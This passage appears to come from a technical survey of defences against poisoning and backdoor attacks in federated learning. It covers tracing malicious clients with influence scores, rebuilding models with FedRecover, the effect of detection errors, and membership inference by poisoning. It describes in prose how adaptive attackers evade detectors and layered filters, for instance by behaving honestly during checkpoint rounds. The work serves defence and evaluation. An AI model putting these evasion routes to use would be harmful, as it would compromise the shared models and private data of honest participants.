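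During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates at selected rounds, called checkpoints. Suppose the deployed model gives input $x$ the wrong label $y$. The server then gives each client an influence score:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_i^{\,t}$$

The sum covers the checkpoints in which client $i$ took part. $w_t$ is the shared model, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, and $\ell$ is the loss when the model should answer $y$. A positive score means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

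Honest clients can also have high scores. If a backdoor makes the model classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, a client with many genuine speed-limit signs also pushes the model towards that label. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, using a random input with the same label $y$. Honest clients with many examples of that label score highly on both inputs, while attackers score highly mainly on the first.

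The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

| Clients | $s_i$ | $s'_i$ | Ratio $s'_i / s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two malicious | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Two honest, with many speed-limit signs | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Other honest clients | −0.1 | 0.0 | Not a suspect |

The server clusters the clients by their two scores and treats clusters with a positive average $s_i$ as suspects. The four suspects have a combined ratio of 2.2/3.4, or 0.65. The server flags each suspect cluster whose ratio is no higher than this, and here it flags only the two malicious clients.

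This rule always flags someone if there is a suspect cluster, because at least one cluster's ratio must be at or below the combined ratio. An operator who applied it to an ordinary mistake would therefore blame honest clients. The researchers report that they can adapt the method to check whether a mistake came from poisoning, and an operator should run this check before applying the rule.

They also report accurate tracing of both existing and adaptive attacks on five datasets. Their theoretical guarantee depends on a formal definition of poisoning and further assumptions. The method focuses on targeted attacks and can't start until someone finds a misclassified input. Clients who planted a different backdoor could escape because they may not have contributed to the mistake under investigation. An attacker who knew the checkpoints in advance could also escape by behaving honestly in those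 rounds.

### Rebuilding the model without them

Once the server has a list of attackers, the simplest repair is to retrain the model from scratch with the remaining clients, but those clients must then repeat all of the training. FedRecover reduces this work by having the server estimate most of their updates from the history it stored during the original training.

The server starts with a new model. In round $t$ of the rebuild, it estimates client $i$'s update as

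$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = \bar g_i^{\,t} + \tilde H_i^{\,t}\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $\bar g_i^{\,t}$ is the update the client sent in the same round of the original training, $\bar w_t$ is the shared model at that time, and $\hat w_t$ is the rebuilt model. The matrix $\tilde H_i^{\,t}$ approximates how the client's gradient changes as the model changes. FLDetector uses a similar formula but shares one matrix among all clients. According to *FedRecover*, a shared matrix can leave the rebuilt model little better than random guessing.

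Estimation errors build up, so the server requests real updates from clients during several warm-up rounds, at regular intervals afterwards, in the last few rounds, and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. With 200 rounds in total, including ten warm-up rounds, a correction every ten rounds and five final rounds, clients would have to compute updates in about 33 rounds, plus any needed to replace unusual estimates.

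FedRecover can work well if the list of attackers is right. In one test on MNIST, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and retraining from scratch both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, but FedRecover reduced the clients' work by an average of 88% compared with retraining.

If the detector misses a malicious client, that client can poison the rebuilt model in the rounds that use real updates. *FedRecover* argues that this does little harm because there are few such rounds. But the client can also poison the estimated rounds, because each estimate starts from the update that the client originally sent, which may be poisoned.

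Khan and colleagues measured the effect of detection errors using FEMNIST with 300 clients, 60 of them malicious. The attack had lowered the original model's accuracy from 82% to 66%. The researchers set the false negative and false positive rates to the same value and rebuilt the model. The middle column of the table is calculated from those rates.

| Both error rates | Malicious share of remaining clients | Result of the rebuild |
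|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 74% accuracy |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | Most clients below 74% |
| 0.3 | 9.7% | 67% accuracy |
| 0.5 | 20% | Every client below 66% |

At 0.3, rebuilding the model gained one point over keeping the poisoned one. Extending the warm-up from 10 to 20 rounds raised the result to 70%. At 0.5, the detector was no better than chance, so it removed half of the honest clients and left the malicious share unchanged. The rebuilt model was less accurate for every client than the poisoned model was overall.

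These results are compatible with the claim in *FedRecover* that the method still works when detection is imperfect, because the paper compares FedRecover with retraining from scratch using the same imperfect list of detected attackers. Retraining with missed attackers can also produce a bad model, so FedRecover can match it and still fail to restore the original accuracy. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the detector found every malicious client.

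An operator should therefore measure the detector's error rates under an adaptive attack before relying on a rebuild. Under Khan and colleagues' attack, FLDetector often had a false negative rate of 1.00, which is higher than any rate tested in the rebuild.

### Where removing clients works better than limiting them

Some poisoning attacks aim to expose private data rather than damage the model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, is in someone's training data. Poisoning makes this easier because the attacker can train the shared model to give a wrong answer for the record, then watch the model's loss. If an honest client holds the record, its training moves the model back towards the right answer, and the change in loss reveals that the record was used in training.

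In a benchmark of poisoning attacks on federated learning, all the defences that limited attackers' influence through coordinate-wise averaging failed, while detecting malicious clients and dropping their updates worked in most cases. The researchers inferred that the model memorises the poison and that its effect rarely fades. Even a small effect may be enough, because the attacker needs only a measurable change in loss, not a badly damaged model.

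Dropping detected clients was the better defence until the same team designed AgrEvader, an attack meant to affect the chosen records as much as possible while avoiding detection. AgrEvader inferred membership correctly in 72.8% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on Texas100, a dataset of hospital records. On average, it was 13.9% more accurate than the strongest earlier attack.

Detection can also strengthen other protection. If a detector removes 10 of 20 malicious clients among 100 and no honest ones, the best possible robustness coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.14. But the operator gets this benefit only by lowering $f$, the number of attackers the aggregation rule allows for, and an adaptive attacker may want them to do that. It is safer to leave $f$ unchanged and treat detection as extra protection.

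### Layers that share a signal can fail together

Operators may hope that attackers who get past one layer of protection will be stopped by the next. If two filters each miss 10% of malicious updates and their misses are independent, only 1% of the updates pass both. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses, given that A missed})$$

If both filters judge the same feature, a poisoned update that passes the first will probably pass the second. If the first filter misses 10% of poisoned updates, nearly 10% will then get past both. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by designing every update to pass both filters, which pushes the probability of passing each one towards 1.

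For example, an operator might add FLTrust's weights to the filter in PVBRF-ID. Both compare an update's direction with a reference from a clean root dataset. An update almost at right angles to the reference, but pointing slightly towards it, passes the filter and keeps some weight. If an attacker poisons the root dataset, both layers fail at once. Capping the length of accepted updates worked better in Aljumaily and colleagues' test because the cap applies whether or not an update looks suspicious.

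When FedRecover is combined with FLDetector, both rely on clients' past updates, and FedRecover rebuilds the model using the clients that FLDetector judged honest. A malicious client whose updates match FLDetector's predictions stays on that list, and FedRecover then bases its estimates on that client's stored updates. In some tests, Khan and colleagues' adaptive attack made FLDetector remove only honest clients. A rebuild using the resulting list would start with a higher share of attackers than the original training had.

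Layers that use different signals can still depend on the same assumption. A trimmed mean and a voting certificate, for example, both tolerate only a limited number of malicious clients, so an attacker who can enrol enough fake clients defeats both. Most filters, as well as FLForensics and FedRecover, require access to each client's update, so encryption that hides individual updates from the server would disable them all.

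| Layer | What it depends on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment checks | Clients' identities | Taking over genuine members |
| Filter on updates | A measurable difference between honest and malicious updates | Updates built to pass |
| Norm clipping | A limit on length | Many clients pushing the same way, or a backdoor that needs only small updates |
| FoundationFL | An honest update being the one copied | Getting a malicious update copied |
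| Voting | Few malicious clients compared with the lead in votes | Fake clients, or inputs with a narrow lead |
| Time limit on clients' training | Attacks taking longer than honest training | Faster hardware or a simpler attack |
| FLForensics | A known mistake and stored updates | A trigger that nobody notices |
| FedRecover | A correct list of attackers and stored updates | A detector that misses attackers |

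The table can help an operator choose layers with different weaknesses, but only a test of the whole system shows whether those layers work together. The attacker in that test should know every layer and try to defeat them all at once. Multiplying miss rates from separate tests would assume that the layers fail independently, when the attacker is trying to make them fail together.

An evaluator can measure what each layer contributes by switching it off and retuning the attack against the remaining layers. Reusing the old attack would be misleading because the attacker may have weakened it to get past the layer that is now off. If the retuned attack does no more damage than the old one did with the layer on, the layer adds no measured protection.
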